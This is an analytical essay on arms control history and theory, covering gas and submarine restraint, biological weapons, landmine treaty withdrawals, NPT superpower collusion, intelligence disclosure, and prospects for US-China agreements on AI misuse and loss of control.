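This suggests that a limit on the amount of arms would save rivals most when offence and defence are fairly evenly balanced. When offence is very strong, a limit on numbers would protect them less, because whoever attacked first would probably win anyway. They would need measures against surprise, such as inspections, buffer zones or forces that can survive an attack. The model also averages the benefits of decisive war over winners and losers, but a government that might lose and cease to exist has good reason to prefer a treaty.

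The theory's broadest claims have not held up well. Nobody has produced a reliable list of offensive weapons, and the European record does not show that war becomes more common whenever offence gains an advantage. Lynn-Jones, though sympathetic to the theory, recommends studying several balances instead of searching for a single one, since the balance between two neighbours may differ from the one across a region or the world. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition Become Conflict?*, finds that policy debates still rely on the idea, for example in arguments about the advantage of moving first with cyber weapons.

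There is more support for the narrower claim that, in a given rivalry, some weapons and deployments make a surprise attack more rewarding, and that leaders act on their beliefs about them. Armies and navies did so in opposite ways in 1914. Such weapons make a limit more valuable, and they make it harder to reach mainly when cheating could bring victory before the other side had time to respond. Negotiators can sometimes lengthen that time even when they disagree about which weapons are offensive. In 1922 they relied on distance across the Pacific, and in 1972 they limited radars that took years to build.

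## Why are some weapons that harm both sides given up and others kept?

Before the Second World War, treaties banned the use of poison gas and barred submarines from sinking merchant ships without first getting the passengers and crew to safety. The main European armies largely avoided using gas on the battlefield throughout the war, but the submarine rules collapsed within weeks. Both weapons could badly hurt either side and both had a terrible reputation, so neither mutual harm nor public horror is enough to make rivals give up a weapon.

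### How retaliation restrains

When both sides have a weapon that is hard to counter, the side that uses it first gains something in battle but then suffers a reprisal it cannot stop. Both may end up worse off than if neither had used it. If only one side has the weapon, the other cannot retaliate in kind, so using it is tempting.

Let *g* be what a state would gain by using the weapon first, *r* what a reprisal in kind would cost it, and *p* the chance of that reprisal. First use pays only if:

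*g* > *pr*

Restraint is therefore the better choice once *p* exceeds *g*/*r*. Some invented numbers show how this threshold moves:

| Situation | *g* | *r* | Restraint pays if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has any protection | 10 | 30 | 33% |
| Both sides have equally good protection | 5 | 15 | 33% |
| Troops have protection, but a reprisal could hit cities | 3 | 30 | 10% |
| The weapon might decide the war | 27 | 30 | 90% |
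| The weapon would almost certainly decide the war | 40 | 30 | Never |

Gas masks and other protection reduce both the gain from using a weapon and the harm from retaliation, so they change the decision only if they reduce one more than the other. In the last row, the weapon is so useful that a state does better by using it even if retaliation is certain.

This reasoning explains why states hold back from using a weapon, but it also gives them a reason to keep it, because each side's stock restrains the other. A state can safely destroy its stock only if its rival does the same or if it has some other way to punish an attack.

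### Scharre and Lamberth's framework

Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth, of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reviewed attempts to limit weapons from ancient Hindu law to the present. They wanted to know which military uses of AI states might agree to limit. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concludes that a limit has the best chance when it is both desirable and feasible, and breaks these down as follows:

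| Factor | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|
| **Desirability** | |
| Perceived military value | States keep nuclear weapons, which are uniquely effective |
| Perceived horribleness | States banned weapons whose fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| Reciprocity | Britain, France and the Soviet Union said the 1925 ban on gas would lapse if an enemy broke it |
| **Feasibility** | |
| Clarity | "No gas" held better than rules that allowed some bombing |
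| Capacity to comply | Submarines could not follow the rules without exposing themselves |
| Capacity to verify | Inspectors check chemical plants; satellites checked missile limits |
| Number of states needed | Two superpowers could settle most Cold War limits |

"Horribleness" can mean that a weapon is cruel, kills civilians indiscriminately, makes crises unstable or threatens the social order. The crossbow threatened the social order because it let a commoner kill a knight. Medieval popes banned its use against Christians, but European armies adopted it anyway.

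Scharre and Lamberth argue that whether states want to limit a weapon depends most on its military value. Most states have renounced gas, but nuclear powers keep their nuclear weapons, which cause far more suffering. Scharre and Lamberth find that a limit's legal status makes little difference. In the First World War, Germany withdrew a saw-backed bayonet without a treaty, after reports that Allied troops would torture and kill soldiers caught with one.

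In war, reciprocity matters most. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. He concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare".

The framework is a useful checklist but hard to prove wrong. It gives no rule for weighing the seven factors, so it can fit almost any result after the event. Clarity is also a matter of judgement. CNAS credits the bans on landmines and cluster munitions with simple rules, but admits that their drafters hid complicated exceptions in the definitions. Australia, for instance, made sure it could keep an artillery shell that releases two anti-tank bomblets.

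### Gas and submarines in two world wars

In 1899 a peace conference at The Hague banned shells that spread asphyxiating gas. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald say that delegates accepted the ban largely because they thought it unimportant, as nobody had yet developed such a shell. On 22 April 1915 German troops at Ypres opened 5,730 canisters of chlorine and let the wind carry it to the Allied lines. Germany argued that the ban covered only projectiles, though its army had already fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians. Britain was also using chlorine within months.

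Gas killed about 90,000 people in the First World War, less than 1% of the dead, and did not break the deadlock. In 1915 its military value was unknown, and desperate generals could hope that it was enormous. By 1939 generals knew that troops with masks could survive it and that it slowed an advance. Each of the main powers also had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas to retaliate with.

The exceptions fit this explanation. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used it in China. Neither Ethiopia nor China could retaliate with gas. Moral objections cannot explain Hitler's restraint on the battlefield, because his government was murdering people with gas in its camps.

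The submarine rules failed partly because crews could hardly obey them. A surface warship could stop a merchant ship, search it and take its crew to safety. A submarine that surfaced gave up its only real protection, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. German submarines mostly followed the rules in 1914, but Britain armed its merchant ships and told their captains to treat any approaching submarine as hostile.

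The two sides were also unequally vulnerable to retaliation in kind. Britain depended on imports, and its surface fleet was already blockading Germany, so Germany had much to gain from sinking merchant ships and little trade left to lose. In 1915 the United States proposed that neither side use submarines against merchant ships except to stop and search them. Germany agreed and Britain refused. At the Washington conference of 1921–22 Britain proposed abolishing submarines, the weapon that threatened it most, but France and others objected.

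In 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to obey the rules, hoping to avoid a wider war. On the day Britain declared war, one of them sank the liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people, and within weeks Germany was relaxing its orders. Hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan, which, like Britain, was an island country that depended on shipping.

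### Retaliation, usefulness, culture or taboo?

Fear of reprisal and doubts about usefulness explain most of this history. They do not explain why several accidents in the Second World War that could have started a gas war did not, or why fear of retaliation restrained governments from using gas but not from bombing each other's cities.

Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, explains responses to the accidents by military culture, meaning an armed service's shared beliefs about the right way to fight. A service that likes a weapon will treat an enemy's accident as a provocation, while one that dislikes the weapon will look for reasons to overlook it.

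In the spring of 1940 British aircraft bombed the Ruhr, and Germany ignored the raids. In August a dozen German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill then sent about 100 bombers to Berlin. The Royal Air Force had built its doctrine on bombing an enemy's homeland, while the Luftwaffe had mainly prepared to support the army.

Neither side's army wanted gas. When Polish mustard gas killed German soldiers at the Jaslo bridge in 1939, German commanders assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In December 1943, in the Italian port of Bari, a German bomb hit an American ship that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The Allies tried to hide what had happened and even censored medical reports.

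By Legro's own scoring, culture correctly predicted whether escalation would follow in all seven of his cases. The older view that armed services always push for escalation was right in three, and the security dilemma was right in two. But some cases are ambiguous. For example, Churchill had asked in July for plans to bomb Berlin from 1 September, so the stray raid on London may have been an excuse for bombing Berlin.

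Culture is also hard to separate from usefulness. The German army disliked gas partly because it would have slowed the fast advances the army relied on, which is a judgement about military value. Britain offers better evidence of culture's influence. After trials in late 1939, officials called gas "a potential weapon of great value", yet the services gave it little attention, which looks more like prejudice than calculation.

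Price and Tannenwald instead attribute the non-use of gas to a taboo that makes it unacceptable whatever its military value. They argue that governments feared gas more than firebombs because earlier bans had already marked it as forbidden. The taboo arose partly by chance. After the First World War, American and British lobbyists exaggerated the danger of gas to win tariffs for the chemical industry and money for gas warfare departments, which frightened the public into supporting a ban. At the Washington conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes pushed one through even though a committee of experts had unanimously advised treating gas like any other weapon.

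Schelling's explanation for the difference between gas and bombing relies less on moral feeling. Both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without discussing it, but a rule of "no bombing of civilians" leads to disputes over whether factories and docks are allowed as targets and whether civilians were hit because of bad aim. Such a limit still depends on earlier bans if those bans made it conspicuous.

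There is good evidence that the stigma against gas grew. In 1915 Germany defended gas as no crueller than artillery. In the 1980s Iraq did not admit using it against Iran until the last year of their war, when it claimed self-defence. Price (2013), in *taboo or not taboo 2*, argued that a large gas attack in Syria had strengthened the taboo, since both sides denied responsibility. But Syria's government used chemical weapons again after joining the treaty that bans them. A denial shows that a government expects to suffer consequences if others blame it for using gas, but that expectation may not be enough to stop it.

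The earlier inequality helps to separate these explanations. Retaliation works through *p* and *r*, and usefulness through *g*. Military culture changes what officials believe *g* to be. A taboo adds a further cost, *s*, so that first use pays only if *g* > *pr* + *s*. Each explanation therefore has its own most telling kind of case:

| Explanation | Most telling evidence | Closest real case |
|---|---|---|
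| Retaliation | A state uses a weapon on a helpless enemy but spares one that could reply | Japan, which used gas mainly against China |
| Usefulness | A state gives up a weapon that its rival may keep | American biological weapons in 1969 |
| Military culture | Two services react differently to similar accidents | British and German air forces in 1940 |
| Taboo | A state withholds a useful weapon from an enemy that cannot reply | The United States against Japan |

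The use of gas in Ethiopia and China does not show whether states refrain from using it because they fear retaliation or because of a taboo. Price and Tannenwald argue that the taboo was weaker outside wars between "civilised" states, but the victims there were also those least able to retaliate.

They regard the Pacific war as a clearer case, because gas would have been very effective against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels and, they say, the United States faced no threat of retaliation. Legro's evidence complicates this, because in 1942 the British army feared Japanese gas attacks on India. By 1944 India was no longer at risk, yet British chiefs still refused to accept evidence that Japan had used gas, which suggests that fear was not the only reason for their restraint. But American planners considered using gas in the invasion of Japan. Japan surrendered first, so nobody knows whether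 the taboo would have held.

Fear of retaliation and the limited usefulness of gas probably did most to prevent a gas war in Europe. Culture helps to explain why accidents did not start one. The taboo against gas probably had a less direct effect. It discouraged armies from preparing for gas warfare, which made gas less useful to them.

### Biological weapons and blinding lasers

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States did not need them to deter a biological attack, because it had nuclear weapons. Its officials also doubted that such slow and unpredictable weapons would be much use in battle, and they did not want poorer states to acquire a cheap means of mass killing.

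The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined the convention but secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992.

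Ken Alibek, who helped to run the Soviet biological weapons programme before emigrating to the United States, later wrote that his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of such weapons. Fear of American weapons may have been one motive, but a secret arsenal does little to deter an enemy that does not know about it. Soviet planners probably saw a use for these weapons that the Americans did not, and without inspections they could build them at little risk. CNAS counts the ban on biological weapons among the most successful agreements despite some violators, which is generous given that the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's two most powerful members, broke it on a huge scale for some twenty years.

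Blinding lasers were easier to give up. In 1995 states agreed to ban lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, before any army had regularly used them. As CNAS concedes, it is not obvious why blinding a soldier is worse than killing him. Armies could keep "dazzlers", which blind people only temporarily but achieve much the same thing in battle. The ban also defines lasers by their purpose rather than their power, so negotiators did not have to predict how the technology would develop.

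The ban has held without inspections, but armies gave up so little that it is weak evidence that moral pressure can outweigh military interest. It better supports the idea that a narrow ban can succeed if states agree to it before their forces come to rely on a weapon, which also matters for autonomous weapons.

### Why Russia's neighbours want landmines again

After a long campaign by charities and other private groups, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa in December 1997 that banned anti-personnel landmines. Russia, China and the United States did not join, but the treaty's members destroyed tens of millions of mines. A similar convention on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets that may lie unexploded for years, followed in 2008.

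Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have now left the Ottawa Treaty, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Poland's withdrawal was the last to take effect, on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first state to do so. Yusupov's *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament* (2026) warns of new risks that states will buy cluster munitions and that the weapons will spread.

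Mines are no less horrible than before. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the highest total since 2020. But the five governments now see more military value in them. All five countries border Russia and have watched it invade Ukraine and lay mines there. Finland and Poland had joined the treaty only in 2012, when an invasion seemed remote and giving up mines seemed unlikely to weaken their defences much.

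Reciprocity gave them no reason to stay in the mine ban, because Russia had never accepted it. Fear of retaliation with mines also does little to discourage their use, because a defender lays them on its own land. Its own civilians may step on them long after the war, so a government must weigh that danger against the chance that mines will slow an invasion. A state that expects to be invaded may reasonably accept a risk that it rejected in peacetime.

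Ukraine has gone further in one respect, by declaring the treaty "suspended" while the war lasts. Global Rift reports that Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow this. Ukraine's decision fits Morrow's finding that states at war rarely hold back when the enemy does not. Gray would see the withdrawals as proof that bans last only while nobody needs the weapon.

The treaty still limits its former members, because those that destroyed their stocks need time and money to buy or make new mines. About 160 states remain in the treaty, but most face no threat like Russia, so their membership does little to test Gray's claim. Norway is a better test because it also borders Russia, and its government said in 2025 that it would stay.

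## When do rivals cooperate against a shared foe?

Besides limiting their own forces, rivals can agree to keep a weapon from a third party. If both would be less safe if the third party had it, preventing this benefits both, and neither has to give up anything it could use against the other.

An example with invented numbers shows why the rivals might need each other. Each would lose 6 if another state acquired nuclear weapons, and stopping that state would mean losing 8 in trade, aid and diplomatic favours. Neither rival would act alone, because it would lose 8 to avoid losing 6. If they shared the loss of 8 equally, each would give up 4 and end up 2 better off, and the balance between them would stay the same.

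The calculation changes if the newcomer is one rival's ally. Sharing the cost can leave both rivals better off only if the newcomer would do them more than 8 of harm in total:

| Who would gain the weapon | Effect on rival A | Effect on rival B | Combined harm | Can both gain by stopping it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state hostile to both | −6 | −6 | 12 | Yes |
| An ally that A expects to follow its lead | +3 | −6 | 3 | No |
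| An ally that A expects to defy it | −5 | −6 | 11 | Yes |
| A state that mainly threatens B | −1 | −6 | 7 | No |

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty as collusion

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is the best-known agreement of this kind, and Vaynman counts it as arms control. Its nuclear-armed members promised not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone else, and the other members promised not to acquire them.

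Scholars have usually explained the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in one of two ways. Some see a grand bargain, in which states gave up the bomb in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Others see a cartel that the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that neither explanation works without the other. Most states preferred a world with few nuclear powers and complied willingly, but a few wanted the bomb regardless. The superpowers had to coerce these holdouts, which was worthwhile only because there were so few. For example, if the treaty brought each superpower a benefit of 60 and coercing each holdout meant a loss of 4, coercion would be worthwhile for at most 15 holdouts.

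Each superpower also needed the other's cooperation to avoid being exploited. If Washington alone had punished an ally for seeking the bomb, Moscow could have offered that ally protection and won it over. Coe and Vaynman call the arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and cooperated at the expense of some other states.

The superpowers could have promoted such a treaty in the 1950s, but each then saw advantages in helping some of its allies towards nuclear weapons. Moscow was assisting China's programme, and Washington was looking for ways to share nuclear weapons with NATO. According to Coe and Vaynman, both superpowers changed their minds after France and China showed how difficult a nuclear-armed ally could be. They had thought their situation matched the second row of the table, but discovered that it matched the third.

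There is good evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Over one week in September 1966, their negotiators met at the Waldorf Astoria Hotel in New York and agreed on wording for the treaty. According to Alberque (2017), in *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements*, Moscow gave up its larger aim of weakening NATO in return for guarantees that West Germany would not control nuclear weapons in peacetime. American warheads could stay in Europe under American control. Coe and Vaynman also compiled data on how the superpowers reacted when other states refused to join the treaty or broke it, and found support for their theory.

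Their account of the motives is more open to dispute. The historian Leopoldo Nuti, one of four scholars responding in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux, 2017), accepts that the superpowers colluded but doubts that trouble with France and China was the main reason. He thinks that once each superpower could destroy the other, both needed to stabilise Europe, and that Moscow's chief concern was always Germany. A Soviet diplomat at the UN said at the time that the treaty was "directed against" West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Miller (2015) attributes the change in American policy to fear that China's 1964 nuclear test would lead one country after another to build the bomb.

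Both superpowers also made exceptions when they had more urgent aims. Moscow did not criticise India's 1974 nuclear test, partly because a nuclear India might help balance China. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington wanted Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, Carter's defence secretary, said the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being".

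Coe and Vaynman conclude that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its enforcement substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, which earlier studies had doubted. In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be as many as 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, but there are nine today. The difference doesn't measure the treaty's effect, because Kennedy's figure was a warning and some of those states might have decided against the bomb anyway.

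### Concerts after great wars

Rivals may also cooperate against an enemy they have already beaten. In a concert of great powers, states that would normally compete for advantage consult each other and show restraint. In *From Balance to Concert*, Jervis (1985) noticed that concerts tend to follow large wars against a state that tried to dominate the rest. The main example is the Concert of Europe, which the victors over Napoleon formed after 1815.

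Jervis explained the pattern with the same payoffs he had used for the security dilemma. If the winning coalition breaks up, the defeated power may recover and threaten the victors again, so they have more to lose from a quarrel. They also have less to gain from cheating one another and less reason to fear being cheated. As in the repeated game described earlier, restraint is easier to sustain when its collapse would do more harm. The members of a concert can also watch each other more closely, which gives them early warning if one is about to break away.

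In May 1946 the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, noted that dividing Germany would remove "the one factor which might hold us and the Russians together", because Britain and the Soviet Union both had an interest in holding down a united Germany. Within a few years each side was rebuilding its own part of Germany as an ally against the other.

A common foe explains only part of the Concert of Europe. *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (Rendall, 2006) examined four crises between 1814 and 1840 and found that the great powers were held in check by both the balance of power and their own restraint. In 1829, for example, Russia passed up a chance to topple the Ottoman Empire, and fear of a French revival does not obviously explain why. Exhaustion after a long war could also make governments cautious, and because concerts follow such wars, its effect is hard to separate from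 that of fear of the defeated state.

### Washington's approach to Moscow in 1963

In the early 1960s Kennedy thought he and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had a common foe in China. Moscow's agreement to aid the Chinese nuclear programme had begun to collapse in 1959, and the two communist powers were quarrelling bitterly. In January 1963 Kennedy told his National Security Council that the main purpose of a nuclear test ban was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb.

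Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, used declassified documents to reconstruct what followed. In April the American military chiefs advised against a unilateral attack on China, because China might retaliate and the war might spread. They thought Soviet cooperation could be "the difference between escalation and quick acquiescence". In May Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, suggested a private exchange of views on China to the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Dobrynin instead complained about the multilateral force, an American plan for a fleet armed with nuclear missiles under NATO control that would give West Germany a say in their use.

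A Pentagon official, Arthur Barber, then drew up a plan for the United States and the Soviet Union to put pressure on China, starting with political persuasion and ending with joint air strikes. He believed that Moscow would never agree unless Washington dropped or greatly changed the multilateral force. Kennedy raised the possibility of giving it up, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved.

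In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate the test ban and to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev would do neither. He played down his quarrel with Beijing and said that China would become "more restrained" once it had the bomb. According to the National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014), he would not admit to being worried. Beijing guessed what Washington wanted, and while Harriman was still in Moscow, its news agency accused the Americans of wooing the Soviet Union to keep China from becoming a nuclear power, the N.Z. Press Association reported. Moscow remained unresponsive in 1964, and China tested its first bomb that October.

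Khrushchev's answer probably did not reflect his real view of a Chinese bomb. In September 1963 the State Department's intelligence bureau concluded that Soviet leaders clearly opposed one (Hughes, 1963, *Soviet Attitude Toward Chinese Communist Acquisition Of A Nuclear-Weapons Capability*). Harriman, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union to the Department of State*, suggested that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the test ban so that China would be isolated when it refused. If so, Moscow was already working against China, but by a much less drastic method than bombing.

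### When a common foe is not enough

The failure in 1963 suggests that rivals cooperate against a common foe only when it threatens each of them enough to justify the action each would have to take. An attack on China, a fellow communist state, could have ruined Khrushchev's standing in the communist movement and perhaps at home, whereas the test ban required little sacrifice from him. Even in Washington, officials disagreed about the danger. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded in 1963 that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia.

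Rivals can cooperate against a shared foe only if neither is using that foe, or a state like it, against the other. Washington was asking Moscow for help against China's bomb while planning to give West Germany a role in nuclear decisions, which Moscow saw as the greater danger. Three years later, the two governments could agree on the wording of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because the plan for a multilateral force had failed, the treaty dealt with West Germany, and it did not require Moscow to attack anyone.

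The rivals must also be able to keep the excluded states from resisting. China went on to build its bomb without Soviet help, and the American chiefs doubted that it would keep to a test ban even if forced to sign. The NPT offered most states something in return for giving up the bomb, which left fewer to coerce. It also helps if would-be nuclear powers have few places to buy what they need. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe, 2019) finds that fewer countries can acquire nuclear materials and technology when the suppliers form a cartel, and that suppliers find it harder to cooperate when several great powers are competing.

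Cooperation of this kind can also weaken long after it succeeds. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, describes the superpowers' work against proliferation as a catalyst for nuclear security worldwide. But since 2014 Russia has accused the United States of breaking the NPT by training its allies to use American nuclear weapons. Alberque says Moscow deliberately accommodated this arrangement in the 1960s.

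### Terrorists and criminals with AI

AI could give the United States and China a shared foe outside both governments. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison (2023) asked whether AI would let individuals or small groups make viruses that could kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. They proposed that the two countries jointly create and lead a system of AI arms control, starting with their leaders' meeting in San Francisco that November.

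The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023) argued that the United States and China were unlikely to cooperate on containing AI. The United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, so it would be asking for China's help while also trying to contain China. The problem resembles Dobrynin's complaint about the multilateral force, but it need not prevent an agreement. The United States and its allies restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the superpowers still agreed on the NPT.

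China and the United States have since moved a little closer to the idea. Their first substantive joint statement on AI and national security, in November 2024, concerned human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Sullivan 2026, *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). After Xi visited the White House in September 2026, the two countries could "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI", according to the Chinese account of the meeting. According to the American account, there would be a dialogue on risks and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, points out that these arrangements include no verification or enforcement, and classes them as confidence-building measures rather than arms control.

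Rivals can cooperate more easily against biological attacks than against criminal hacking. A contagious virus could spread to both countries wherever someone released it, so neither government could safely let a terrorist group develop one for use against the other. Hackers, however, can choose their victims. A government that shelters hackers who attack only its rival may see them as useful (second row of the table) and so have little reason to help stop them.

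Neither government can bargain with terrorists as the superpowers did with states that gave up the bomb, so they would have to work through the companies and countries that supply the technology. The Strategist suggested starting with the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, and extending its work to AI models that could help someone build such weapons. China does not belong to the group, so its companies could still supply what the members withheld.

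A supplier cartel would also have less control over AI than it had over nuclear weapons. Plutonium and highly enriched uranium are scarce and hard to make, but anyone can copy an AI model once its developer has published it. If American companies withheld a dangerous model but a Chinese company published a similar one, or the reverse, withholding it would achieve very little. Washington and Beijing would therefore need to agree on what their companies may release, even if they agreed on nothing else about AI.

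### Would an uncontrolled AI be a common enemy?

Some people argue that an AI system beyond human control would be a foe of every government, whoever built it. Kissinger and Allison asked whether machines with superhuman capabilities would threaten humanity's position. They warned that unconstrained progress in AI could have catastrophic consequences, in a passage quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #24*. On this view, Washington and Beijing could compete over everything else and still share an interest in preventing such a system, much as the superpowers shared an interest in stopping more states from acquiring nuclear weapons.

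The comparison with the NPT only partly holds, because the superpowers could deny the bomb to others and keep their own, while the most likely builders of an uncontrollable AI are the leading AI powers themselves. To prevent such an AI from being built, they might have to limit their own most capable systems. This would affect their contest with each other and raise the usual fear that the other side will cheat.

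Governments also disagree about how likely the danger is, and small differences can matter. Suppose a government values winning an AI race at 10, losing it at −10, and an AI escaping control at −100. If it gives itself an 80% chance of winning, it expects to gain 6 from racing, ignoring the risk of losing control. If it values a mutual limit at 0, it will prefer the limit only if it puts that risk above 6%. If one government puts the risk at 10% and its rival puts it at 1%, only the first will want a limit. It would gain little by stopping alone, because it would lose the race and still face the danger from its rival's system.

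Their public statements are consistent with either view. The Chinese account of the September meeting affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control", but a government can say so without believing that control is in much danger. Trump has also said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan calls for seizing "the commanding heights" of science and technology. Lonergan adds that Beijing sees AI partly as a risk to the Communist Party's rule, so the two governments may not mean quite the same thing by "control".

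Outsiders cannot easily tell how worried a government is. In 1963 Khrushchev told Harriman that a Chinese bomb was nothing to fear, but within two months American analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not want China to have one. A government that is privately afraid of losing control of AI may likewise play down the danger, either to avoid looking weak or to win more concessions from its rival in an agreement.

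## How does sharing information with allies affect agreements?

What a government tells its allies can help or hinder an arms limit with a rival. Allies who pool intelligence are more likely to detect cheating and can punish it together. Allies who rely on another state's weapons for protection may oppose a deal, or seek weapons of their own, if nobody consults them. Shared warnings and defences make allies harder to attack, which makes a limit safer to accept but also less necessary.

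### Catching and punishing a cheat

Suppose a rival would gain 10 by secretly breaking a limit. Each of three allies has a 40% chance of noticing by its own means. If they pool what they find, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. If a cheat who is caught loses 15 when one ally responds and 30 when all three do, its expected loss is:

| | One ally responds | All three respond |
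|---|---|---|
| One ally watches | 6 | 12 |
| Three allies pool intelligence | 12 | 24 |

A state gains from cheating only in the top left cell. The 78% is based on the assumption that each ally might spot something the others miss. If all three depend on the same American satellites, sharing information hardly improves detection, and the benefit comes from persuading the other two to act.

International inspectors can also use what spies and satellites find. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, argues that inspectors and national intelligence agencies complement each other, because the agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret cheating, while inspectors can visit a site and their reports have more legitimacy. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, failed to discover Iraq's bomb programme before the Gulf War.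 The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* attributes this failure partly to Washington's reluctance to share intelligence.

### The disclosure dilemma

A government that catches a violator may still keep quiet. In *Secrets in Global Governance*, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson describe a "disclosure dilemma", in which releasing evidence would help incriminate the violator but would also let others adapt in ways that harm whoever released it. When Germany published drone photographs of mass graves in the former Yugoslavia, for example, Serbian leaders destroyed the graves. Five months after the United States published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, the head of the CIA complained that the publicity had damaged the agency's ability to collect intelligence. Leaving out sensitive details protects the source but makes the accusation easier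 to deny.

Their remedy is an international body that can examine the evidence in confidence and publish only its conclusions. Carnegie and Carson (2019), in *The Disclosure Dilemma*, found that once the IAEA protected intelligence better, states shared more of it and the number of suspected nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained stronger inspection powers in the 1990s, so better secrecy may not fully explain these changes. A body that relies on intelligence from states gives those states some control over whom it investigates.

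Publicizing a violation can do harm even when it puts no source at risk. In an earlier article, *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that news of a violation can lead other states to break the same rule, either because the violator now threatens them or because they conclude that fewer states obey the rule than they had thought.

A simplified version of their argument shows when a government should keep quiet. Let *r* be the chance that publicity makes the violator stop, and *v* the chance that, if it does not stop, one other state copies it. Secrecy leaves one violator. Publicity leaves an expected (1 − *r*)(1 + *v*), which is less than one only if:

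*r* > *v* / (1 + *v*)

If the other state has an even chance of copying the violator, publicity is better than secrecy only if its chance of working is more than one in three. If nobody would copy the violator, publicity can do no harm, and it spares the government the embarrassment of having someone else expose the secret.

Carnegie and Carson checked this reasoning against 13 nuclear programmes that the United States knew about. The United States concealed what it knew in five cases: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq before 1990. Carnegie and Carson coded these as the only cases in which American officials thought both that the violator was unlikely to stop and that other states were likely to follow.

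The Israeli case is the best documented. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a bomb and would not give it up. They feared that Arab states would ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries as far away as India, Japan and Sweden might build bombs too. Henry Kissinger told President Nixon that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the arsenal secret. The *New York Times* reported its probable existence the following year, but Washington still hoped that enough doubt would remain to discourage other countries from following Israel.

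The perfect score in 13 cases is weaker evidence than it seems, because the United States had other reasons to protect some of these governments. Israel was a friend, and in the 1980s the United States needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. Carnegie and Carson say the Pakistani case has more than one cause. The Israeli documents are stronger evidence than the overall count, because they record officials making the argument themselves.

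### Satellite photographs of North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit IAEA inspectors until 1992. It told them it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one operation. A former IAEA official recalls in PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards* that the North Koreans readily let inspectors take samples because they did not know how much laboratory analysis could reveal. The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium several times.

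To work out how much plutonium North Korea had made, the inspectors needed to examine the waste. American satellite photographs showed two probable waste stores that North Korea had not declared, one of them under a mound of earth planted with trees. CIA analysts fought the State Department to keep the photographs secret, according to Brookings' *A Cornered Dog Will Sometimes Bite* (2004), but the CIA's director, Robert Gates, decided to release them. On 22 February 1993, IAEA officials showed them in a closed session to the 35 governments on the IAEA's board, including Libya, which was interested in getting the bomb itself.

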